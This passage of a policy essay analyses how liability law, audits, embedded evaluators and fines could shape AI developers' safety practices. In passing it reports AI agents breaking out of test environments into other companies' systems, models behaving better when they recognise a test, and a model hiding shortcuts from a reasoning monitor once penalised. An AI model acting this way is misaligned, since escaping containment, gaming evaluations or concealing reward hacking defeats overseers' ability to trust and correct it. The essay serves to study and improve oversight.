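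Researchers would need far better data to go further. *Building Better Compliance*, a Texas Law Review article, points out that the United States regularly surveys households about crime but collects nothing comparable on corporate compliance. Stucke's *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* observes that corporate crime and ineffective programmes have persisted even though the guidelines offer lower fines.

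The chip maker Intel's antitrust programme shows how hard it is to judge a compliance programme, even from close up. Haugh's *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017) opens with this programme, which outside experts called a "valuable model" for other companies. Intel taught employees basic rules, such as no price fixing and no exclusive contracts, then searched for evidence of its own illegality, as an aggressive regulator would. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their chips from it. The EU courts later annulled the decision on the rebates because the Commission's analysis was inadequate. In 2023 the Commission imposed a smaller fine for the rest of the case, which concerned payments to computer makers to delay or cancel products containing a rival's chips. The programme was clearly a serious effort, but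 it did not prevent those payments.

### When judges trust the paperwork

The best evidence that courts can mistake documents for conduct comes from American employment discrimination cases. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, analysed about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It describes how employers set up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies and come to regard them as signs of fair treatment. Lawyers and judges then adopt the same view, so employers help define the standard by which courts judge them. The study found that judges deferred to such structures more over time, and were most likely to do so when they had to rule on something they could not observe directly.

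Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data in 2015 to study which side won. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of a policy as a sign that no discrimination had occurred, without seriously examining the policy. This deference may not have caused all of those victories, because the researchers could not fully measure how strong each employee's evidence was. A judge might have mentioned a policy in passing because the claim was hopeless anyway.

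The contrast with the sentencing figures arises because a sentencing judge already knows that a crime was committed. In a discrimination case, the judge must decide whether anything wrong happened at all, and a tidy policy makes innocence seem plausible. A case about an AI agent would combine both situations. Nobody may dispute that the agent broke into another company's systems, but the judge would have to infer from technical documents whether the developer had been careful. Judges with no experience of containing AI agents would be tempted to defer to whatever the industry calls good practice.

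### The Gujarat experiment

The main evidence that a better design can reduce this kind of gaming comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The audit system had impressive formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking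 them. The regulator only skimmed the reports because it did not believe them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region and changed four things:

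- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor;
- a central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

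The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the technical agency also took readings at a random sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. Under the reformed system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a reduction of about 80%. They also reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system.

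A survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution at plants in the reformed system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some auditors worked under both systems simultaneously and reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so the problem lay mainly in the terms of their work rather than in the selection of dishonest auditors. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Pollution is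 unusually easy to check because a second inspector can hold a probe in the same chimney, whereas nobody can yet measure an AI laboratory's safety that way.

### Safety frameworks that a company can rewrite

A court would probably read an AI developer's safety framework before any other document, and the developer can change that framework. Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited that decision in a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Anthropic had argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

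That may be a good argument about policy, and Anthropic made the change openly. But the change shows how little a company's own promise protects the public. A decision to keep training could have breached the framework in January and complied with it in March, although the danger was the same. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason for it. This prevents secret changes, but a developer can still weaken its promises openly. A court should ask which version applied when the company learned of the danger, and should expect a convincing explanation for any rule the company dropped shortly before it would have applied.

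Companies also choose how to describe where they stand relative to their own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace, while conceding in the private version that the pace might have more than doubled. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

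The false readings in Gujarat also fell just under a limit, but the two cases are only partly alike. Nobody has accused Anthropic of inventing a number, 1.97 is less than 2, and the company gave METR the private version. Still, people who read only the public report would have been more confident than the company was. A court in an organizational fault case should therefore ask for the internal version of any safety report the company offers in its defence.

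### Good results from models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Test results can therefore mislead, even though they look like better evidence than policies because they concern what an AI system does. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem as one reason testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo Research adds that serious risks can arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For this reason, tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

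Volkswagen's cars recognized official tests because people had written software to do so, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anybody at the company wanting it to. The developer may then submit excellent results in good faith, and a search of its emails will find no evidence of dishonesty.

Google described a related problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who counted only those. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

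Google's experiment is only an analogy for what happens in companies, because it involved a model in training, whereas company staff can foresee an inspection, object to a practice or resign. But it illustrates the danger of penalizing a visible sign of wrongdoing. If a law penalized a developer for every worrying message in its files about an agent, employees might stop writing such messages while the agents behaved as before.

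### Evaluators inside the company

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to their internal systems. This access lets them see how a company works, which makes cosmetic compliance harder. But each company chose its own evaluators and set the terms, much as the plants in Gujarat once did.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that also took part in the investigation at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people and is provided with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk assessments but can require METR to remove some non-public information.

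METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows how those terms work in practice. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, most of them before the October announcement, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

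That reason is plausible, and METR could at least disclose the redactions and explain which conclusions depended on them, but outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was better in this respect because the companies had removed nothing important beyond what the report explicitly noted.

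OpenAI set out its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The programme involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which examines the internal workings of models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay with "scoped" access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, including a rule on conversations with staff. The table compares the published terms, and a dash marks missing information.

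| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people with continuing access | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
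| Payment | None for the first assessment, apart from free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| Conversations with staff | About fifteen interviews for the first assessment | – | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
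| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient of the full version | – | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | – |

Anthropic's terms are better overall, mainly because the access is broader. The worst of OpenAI's restrictions on Transluce is the rule against publishing results on internal-only models, which would prevent Transluce from publishing its test results on a model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's promise not to suppress findings just because they are unfavourable is valuable, and Anthropic should publish the same promise if it hasn't already.

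OpenAI's critics also object to the limits on informal contact between assessors and staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In a case like the Hugging Face one, where the warnings were scattered among teams, an evaluator who could speak only to approved staff might never meet the engineer who had noticed the message board.

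Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that bank supervisors have government backing.

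METR's recent conduct partly answers the charge of bias, since it published an unwelcome finding about the early warning threshold and drew attention to the redactions. But the objection about authority is correct. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*, so it does not need Anthropic's fees, but it does need Anthropic to grant it access. Depending on developers for access could make AI evaluators as cautious as the auditors in Gujarat who depended on plants for money. Anthropic's own criteria call for evaluators that do not depend on the company financially or operationally, and no evaluator can meet the second condition while the company controls access.

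### Making the defence harder to game

The lesson from Gujarat is that companies should not choose their own auditors. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to developers at random and pay them from a levy on the industry. Developers would still need a way to object to an evaluator with a genuine conflict of interest or a poor security record, but the regulator should decide on the objection. However, few people can do this work. If the list contains only five organizations and all of them already work with the same developers, random assignment will change little. Illinois has until 2028 to prepare for its compulsory audits. If developers can choose and pay the auditors, those audits will have the weakness that the Gujarat experiment removed.

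Surprise checks may be easier to introduce. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces selected at random for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were not selected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others. An inspector at an AI developer could pick a running test without notice and try to reach the public internet from inside it. A second evaluator could also repeat a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests, as the technical agency did in Gujarat, if the developer had kept the same model and test environment.

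A regulator should be wary of judging developers by the number of incidents they report, because a developer with poor monitoring finds few incidents and so looks better than one with good monitoring. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by the economist Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Suppose outside testers stage 50 harmless escape attempts over a year and the developer's monitoring catches 35. Its detection rate is 70%, and the developer cannot raise that rate by withholding reports.

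METR already does something close to this. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found weaknesses. Such tests are the best available evidence that a control works, but a company will be reluctant to allow them if prosecutors can use every weakness against it.

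Employees can often tell that a control exists only for show long before an auditor can. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but its main protection covers those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices an agent on the internet may have to rely on more general laws. Legislators should extend the protection to everyone who works at the developer, including contractors, and let them speak to an embedded evaluator without the company's approval.

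Evaluators also need a right to publish that does not depend on the company's goodwill. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from an AI governance research organization, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. Some redactions will always be necessary because a full account of a containment flaw could help attackers. The law should therefore require evaluators to give an unredacted copy to the regulator, which could overrule excessive redactions. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but that committee is part of the organization being assessed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect a developer's decisions. Giving a regulator the power to stop a dangerous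 test would make developers take the findings into account.

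## What the rule would reward inside an AI company

A law on organizational fault makes AI agents safer only if it changes which precautions are worth paying for. Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that a company buys a precaution when it costs less than the expected penalty it avoids. Companies also worry about their reputation, and many of their staff care about safety for its own sake, but the assumption helps show whether a rule encourages or discourages a precaution.

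### The price of a precaution

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Before a company pays, something must go wrong, the authorities must find out and bring a case, and a court must convict. On this model a company buys a precaution if:

C < F × (v₀ × d₀ × a₀ − v₁ × d₁ × a₁)

- C is the cost of the precaution.
- F is the fine.
- v is the chance of a violation.
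- d is the chance that the authorities detect a violation and bring a case.
- a is the chance that the court then convicts.
- The subscript 0 marks a value without the precaution, and 1 marks the value with it.

The court's accuracy affects a. In an organizational fault case, a perfectly accurate court would convict every careless company (a₀ = 1) and no careful one (a₁ = 0). Under strict liability both values are 1, because care is no defence.

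Suppose the bed manufacturer could have a manager approve its AI agent's payments, at a cost of £20,000 a year. The fine for a bribe is £1 million. Approvals would cut the yearly chance of a bribe from 10% to 2%, and the authorities would prosecute half of all bribes. Courts would convict 90% of prosecuted manufacturers that had no approvals and 10% of those that did. Approvals would therefore reduce the expected yearly fine from £45,000 to £1,000, saving the manufacturer £24,000 a year after their cost.

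The manufacturer could instead spend £2,000 on a written policy that nobody follows, which leaves the chance of a bribe at 10%. If the court recognizes that the policy is ignored, the manufacturer has wasted its money. But if the policy cuts the chance of conviction to 20%, the expected fine falls to £10,000 and the manufacturer comes out £33,000 ahead. With such a court, the fine would have to exceed £2 million before the real control became cheaper overall.

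### Why liability can discourage monitoring

Monitoring makes the authorities more likely to discover a bribe because it produces evidence, whereas payment approvals do not affect that chance. The law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that corporate liability can therefore backfire. A company that watches its staff more closely prevents some crimes but uncovers others, which it then has to pay for.

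Consider an AI developer facing a fine of $100 million under a rule with no compliance defence, so that every case ends in conviction.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 60% |
| Expected fine | $2 million | $6 million |
| Cost of monitoring | None | $0.5 million |
| Total expected cost | $2 million | $6.5 million |

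Monitoring halves the number of violations but leaves the developer $4.5 million worse off. It saves the developer money only if the law cuts the fine by more than 75% for a developer that monitors and reports itself. At exactly 75%, the fine is $25 million and the expected fine is $1.5 million. Adding the cost of monitoring brings the total to $2 million, the same as without monitoring.

Suppose the developer instead spent the same half-million dollars on a better-sealed test environment, which also halved violations but left the chance of detection at 10%. The expected fine would fall to $1 million, and the total cost to $1.5 million, without any discount. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) calls such steps preventive measures and distinguishes them from policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting. It finds that strict liability can produce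 the right amount of prevention but tends to discourage policing.

Their main solution is a "composite" regime, which sets the standard fine high and greatly reduces it for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. A company that did all three would still pay a residual fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If each violation in the example caused $10 million of harm, the residual fine would be about $16.7 million ($10 million ÷ 0.6). The developer's total expected cost with monitoring would be $1.5 million, so monitoring would save it money, and it would still bear the cost of harm that its precautions failed to prevent.

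A discount large enough to make monitoring worthwhile may still be too small to make a company report the violations it finds. If the company reports, it faces a certain fine, and if it stays silent, it may escape one. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, gives the example of a crime that the government has a 20% chance of detecting and punishing on its own. The company gains by reporting only if the discount exceeds 80%. If the chance were 10%, the discount would have to exceed 90%.

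American sentencing rules often fall short of this. The usual credit for an effective compliance programme cuts the fine by 60%, which would not make monitoring worth its cost in the example. A company that reports a crime and cooperates gets a further five points off its culpability score. For a company that starts at five points, this cuts the fine range by at least 90%. A large company whose senior managers took part can start at ten, and the same reduction only halves the range. Arlen objects that the reward is smallest where the government most needs the company's help.

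There is some evidence that the rules had little effect. Research that Arlen co-wrote and cites found that crimes at publicly traded companies went on for as long after the guidelines took effect in 1991 as before. One would expect this if companies were no quicker to find and report crimes, though other changes could have hidden an improvement. Another study she cites found that companies that reported their own accounting errors to the securities regulator were significantly more likely to face sanctions. Since 1999, federal prosecutors have offered a larger reward, often letting companies that report and cooperate avoid conviction.

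### When discounts make wrongdoing cheaper

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) object that discounts for self-reporting or compliance programmes can increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable. Suppose a risky series of agent tests is worth $1.5 million to the developer. If the expected fine were $2 million, the developer would cancel the tests. With monitoring and a 90% discount, the monitoring and the expected fine would together cost $1.1 million, so the developer would go ahead.

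A legislature can avoid this by raising the standard fine before applying the discount. If the standard fine were $400 million and the discount 75%, a developer that monitored would face the original $100 million. Its total expected cost would be $6.5 million, compared with $8 million without monitoring. It would have good reason to monitor and no reason to run the tests. This works only if prosecutors seek the higher fine from companies that kept quiet.

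These arguments favour a discount over a full compliance defence. Arlen opposes the compliance defence but supports deferred prosecution agreements, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. A ProMarket article on deterrence likewise argues that countries should not exempt companies from liability for adopting an "ostensibly effective" programme. A full defence rewards a company for the system it had before the crime, but gives it no separate reward for reporting the crime afterwards. A company unsure whether its system was good enough takes a serious risk by reporting.

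A compliance defence may still be necessary in criminal law, because it is hard to justify condemning a company that was not at fault. Legislators could keep the defence for the criminal charge and encourage reporting by offering a large discount on a separate administrative penalty.

### Monitoring an agent that has nothing to lose

Monitoring employees works partly because people who expect to be caught commit fewer crimes. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI agent has no career or professional standing to protect, and that prison cannot deter it. Liability affects an agent only through the people who decide what it can do. Monitoring agents therefore reduces violations only if someone acts on the results, for example by stopping a test or changing how the company trains its models.

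OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the suspicious scanning in June and let the run continue. In the model's terms, the monitoring raised the chance of a successful case against the company and did little to lower the chance of a violation. A second AI model that can block an agent's next action mainly lowers the chance of a violation, since it can stop a break-in before there is anything to report. Almost any rule with a substantial fine would give a developer a reason to buy such a system. Arlen's perverse effect is much more likely to discourage reviews of past records.

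DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. He also argues that liability must lead to controls and usable records before an agent acts, or it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

### Logs, incident reports and lawyers

Liability is unlikely to stop developers from recording what their agents do, because engineers need the logs to find faults and improve the models. It could more easily lead developers to keep the logs for less time. A developer could delete logs after 30 days and cite storage costs or privacy. Early deletion makes detection less likely and helps the company in court if the prosecution bears the burden of proof.

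Internal incident reports carry more legal risk. If an engineer writes that the agents are online again and nobody acts, the message proves that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might tell the engineer to phone next time, which would leave the next shift without a written record.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability, and companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. According to the paper, there is no reason to think AI will be an exception. This is a prediction, but a reasonable one, since AI companies face the same choice and can hire the same law firms.

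Legal privilege is the usual way to keep such findings confidential. It protects communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and often documents prepared for litigation. A developer's logs do not become privileged just because a lawyer has a copy. But the developer could have a law firm hire the investigators, so that their report on a break-in goes to the lawyers. The engineers who need the findings may then get only a short, carefully worded summary.

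By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had gone further for environmental audits by giving them some form of privilege, and some states gave immunity to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the audit privileges did not give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A privilege makes it safer for a company to look for problems but gives it no reason to tell anyone what it found, including the victim of a break-in by an AI agent, who may be the person who most needs to know.

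A conditional safe harbour is more promising. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. A comparable scheme in aviation gives people limited protection from penalties when they promptly report certain unintentional violations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the immunity provisions in aviation, but the safe harbours it discusses for AI cover outside researchers, not AI companies.

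A good compromise would bar prosecutors from using a promptly filed, honest incident report as evidence of guilt, but let them use the logs and question witnesses. The engineer would then have no legal reason to avoid writing the message, and the company could still be prosecuted for a violation it reported.

### Would the law have encouraged Anthropic's search?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 old test runs that found the company's first three known break-ins, the earliest from April. The company had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, the authorities would probably never have learned of these break-ins.

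| Rule | Likely effect on a search of old test runs |
|---|---|
| Strict criminal liability without a discount | Discourages it, because finding a break-in makes a fine much more likely |
| Failure-to-prevent offence with a compliance defence | Mixed: regular reviews help to show good procedures, but a one-off search comes too late to improve the procedures at the time of the break-in |
| Duty to report known incidents | Discourages it if the company can safely avoid finding out |
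| Discount for searching, reporting and repairing | Encourages it only if the discount is very large |
| Duty to keep and review logs, with its own penalty | Encourages it whether or not a break-in has occurred |

Discounts for self-reporting work badly for hidden break-ins. If outsiders had a 2% chance of discovering an incident, a developer that had found it would benefit from reporting it only if the discount exceeded 98%. That is almost complete immunity, which the public might not accept after serious harm.

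A duty to review logs avoids this problem because an inspector can check whether the reviews happened without first proving a break-in. In the developer example, monitoring costs $4.5 million more than not monitoring. A $10 million penalty for failing to monitor, with an 80% chance of enforcement, would add $8 million to the expected cost of not monitoring, making monitoring cheaper even with no discount on the main fine. Legislators should combine this duty with a moderate discount for reporting, since a company can review its logs and still not report what it finds.

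The quality of a search also matters. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, the records of what its models did in each test. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Preparing for an outside review had therefore exposed a gap in the company's own search. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude, which found no further cases as serious as the four already known. The episode also suggests that AI has made searching easy enough that the main obstacle is a company's reluctance to learn what it might find.

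Anthropic searched even though no law clearly rewarded it for doing so, which the simple model does not predict. OpenAI's disclosure had put pressure on the industry, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so hidden break-ins could have caused it serious trouble with investors. Its staff may also have thought searching was the right thing to do. The published facts do not show how much each factor mattered.

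In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October, the agency demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). There is no evidence that the companies' own disclosures caused the investigation, which began in the summer. A lawyer at another developer could still conclude that disclosure is dangerous, especially if the FTC treats companies that reported incidents no better than those that kept quiet.

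### Evidence and prediction

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how AI companies respond to liability or disclosure duties, partly because the laws are so new. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that California penalizes developers that fail to report critical safety incidents but creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Even a study of the California law would therefore reveal little about the effect of liability. For now, researchers can only use incentives and evidence from other industries to predict how AI companies will respond.

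Developers would hire more people to contain and monitor agents, and more people to document those precautions. The balance would depend on what evidence courts rely on. If judges mainly read policies, a lawyer who writes a good policy would be worth more to the company than an engineer who closes a route to the internet. Surprise tests by inspectors would make the engineer more valuable. Exposing on-call staff to personal blame could also make the most important safety jobs the hardest to fill.

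**Release timing.** Liability alone is more likely to lead to cheap precautions than to long delays, unless the fine is enormous or a regulator can block the release. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day, and a proper safety review would delay it by ten days. If those sales are lost for good, the delay costs $100 million. The company would not wait just to avoid an expected fine of $2 million. Liability could also lead developers to start safety work earlier, when problems are cheaper to fix and fixing them does not delay the launch.

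**Internal deployment.** A rule that applied only to public releases would reward a developer for keeping its riskiest models in-house. The developer could use them to write software or train other models and face less liability than a competitor that sold a safer product. Slabe's proposed offence removes this advantage by counting internal use as deployment. *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes a stronger incentive for openness. A developer that kept its methods closed would have to disprove responsibility for every reported harm, while one that registered its training practices with a public authority would be judged against a recognized standard. *The Conscience Fallacy* accepts that this would slow development. It could also be nearly impossible to prove that a model did not cause a harm.

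**Contracts.** Developers already try to limit what they owe their customers. Anthropic warned investors that the caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. A new offence would probably lead developers to add more terms requiring customers to approve risky actions or cover the developer's losses. Such terms are useful when they give a task, such as setting a spending limit, to the company best placed to do it. But if they make customers responsible for flaws that only the developer can detect, they weaken the incentive the law was meant to create. Criminal liability has one advantage over damages here, because a developer cannot transfer a conviction by contract.

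Monitoring has fixed costs that fall more heavily on small companies. The half-million dollars in the example is 10% of turnover for a developer that sells $5 million a year, but a negligible share for OpenAI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers the fixed, upfront costs of safety research as a possible distortion in the industry. Small companies might respond by renting test environments and monitoring from specialists. That would help if the specialists were good, but a flaw at one supplier could affect all of its customers. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built.

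**Open-weight releases.** A developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot monitor the copies, so a rule that judged only monitoring would excuse it from the most expensive duties. The developer might then publish a dangerous model partly to end its responsibility. But liability for everything done with every copy could stop companies from publishing even fairly safe models, or shift publication to countries with no such law. The rule would avoid both problems if it judged whether the release itself was reasonable.

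### Fixed fines and fines based on turnover

A fixed fine gives a large company less reason to change than a small one, because the large company usually earns more from taking the risk. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. At that rate, the maximum Italian fine for omitting AI safety measures equals less than half an hour of sales, and a $100 million fine equals about 18 hours of sales.

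The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which would raise the expected fine in the example without monitoring from $2 million to $30 million. Under the fixed fine, a precaution that halved violations without affecting detection would be worth $1 million to the developer. Under the turnover-based fine, it would be worth up to $15 million, which could pay for far better test environments.

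A larger fine does much less to encourage monitoring. Without a discount, the expected fine for a developer that monitors would be $90 million, three times that of one that doesn't. The discount needed to make monitoring worthwhile would fall only from 75% to about 67%. It could never fall below two-thirds in this example, however large the fine, because monitoring triples the chance of paying the fine. A legislature that raised fines without rewarding monitoring would therefore encourage developers to prevent break-ins, but also to avoid finding those that happened.

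Turnover is a better basis than profit for fining AI developers. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so a fine based on its profit would have been zero. But turnover measures a company's size, not the danger it created. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales might use one small AI agent to order vegetables, while a start-up with almost no sales might train a very dangerous model. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million partly addresses the problem of low turnover, since it applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million.

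The 3% is a maximum, and a regulator can impose much less. The Act also uses turnover from the previous financial year, which understates the current size of a company whose sales are growing quickly. The best approach would be to set the fine by the seriousness of the failure and the harm it risked, then use turnover to make the amount matter to the company. The discount for monitoring and reporting should be applied last and be large enough to change a company's decision about whether to do them.

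### Making executives liable too

Managers make a company's decisions, and their incentives can differ from those of the shareholders who pay the fine. Suppose the head of research owns 0.1% of the company and will receive a $2 million bonus if a model launches this quarter. Skipping a safety review raises the company's expected fine by $2 million, but the head of research bears only $2,000 of that loss. Admati and colleagues find that pay contracts often undermine enforcement in this way, including enforcement aimed at the managers themselves.

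The *Dotterweich* and *Park* cases, which Slabe cites as precedents for his offence, offer a possible supplement. John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, knew that inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses and had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that responsible officers have a duty to seek out and remedy violations and to put preventive measures in place. Park was fined only $250, but the law on AI agents most needs the duty to seek out violations, because it stops executives from using their failure to ask questions as a defence.

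In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) explains why managers are attractive targets for such rules even when they commit no crime themselves. They have power over employees, and their collective conduct can create a culture that leads to crime. But he argues that individual criminal liability has limits here, which is a reason to keep corporate liability. At OpenAI, the warnings were spread over several teams, and punishing one executive would not by itself have brought those warnings together.

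Executive liability can also have a perverse effect like the one Arlen describes. If a written warning exposes an executive to prosecution, staff may learn not to send one. A company might also give the title of "responsible officer" to a junior manager with no power to stop a profitable test. Nobody might then be liable, because powerlessness is a defence under *Park*.

To avoid this, the law could require each developer to name in advance a senior executive with the authority to stop any test or internal use of an agent. That executive would be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to find and contain dangerous behaviour, and would receive credit for reporting it promptly. British banking regulators can already fine or ban a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. For AI developers, similar civil penalties and the repayment of bonuses would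 be a sensible first step. Prison should require proof that the executive knew of a serious danger and disregarded it, because a $250 fine for ordinary carelessness is much easier to justify than a prison sentence.

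## Strict liability as the main alternative

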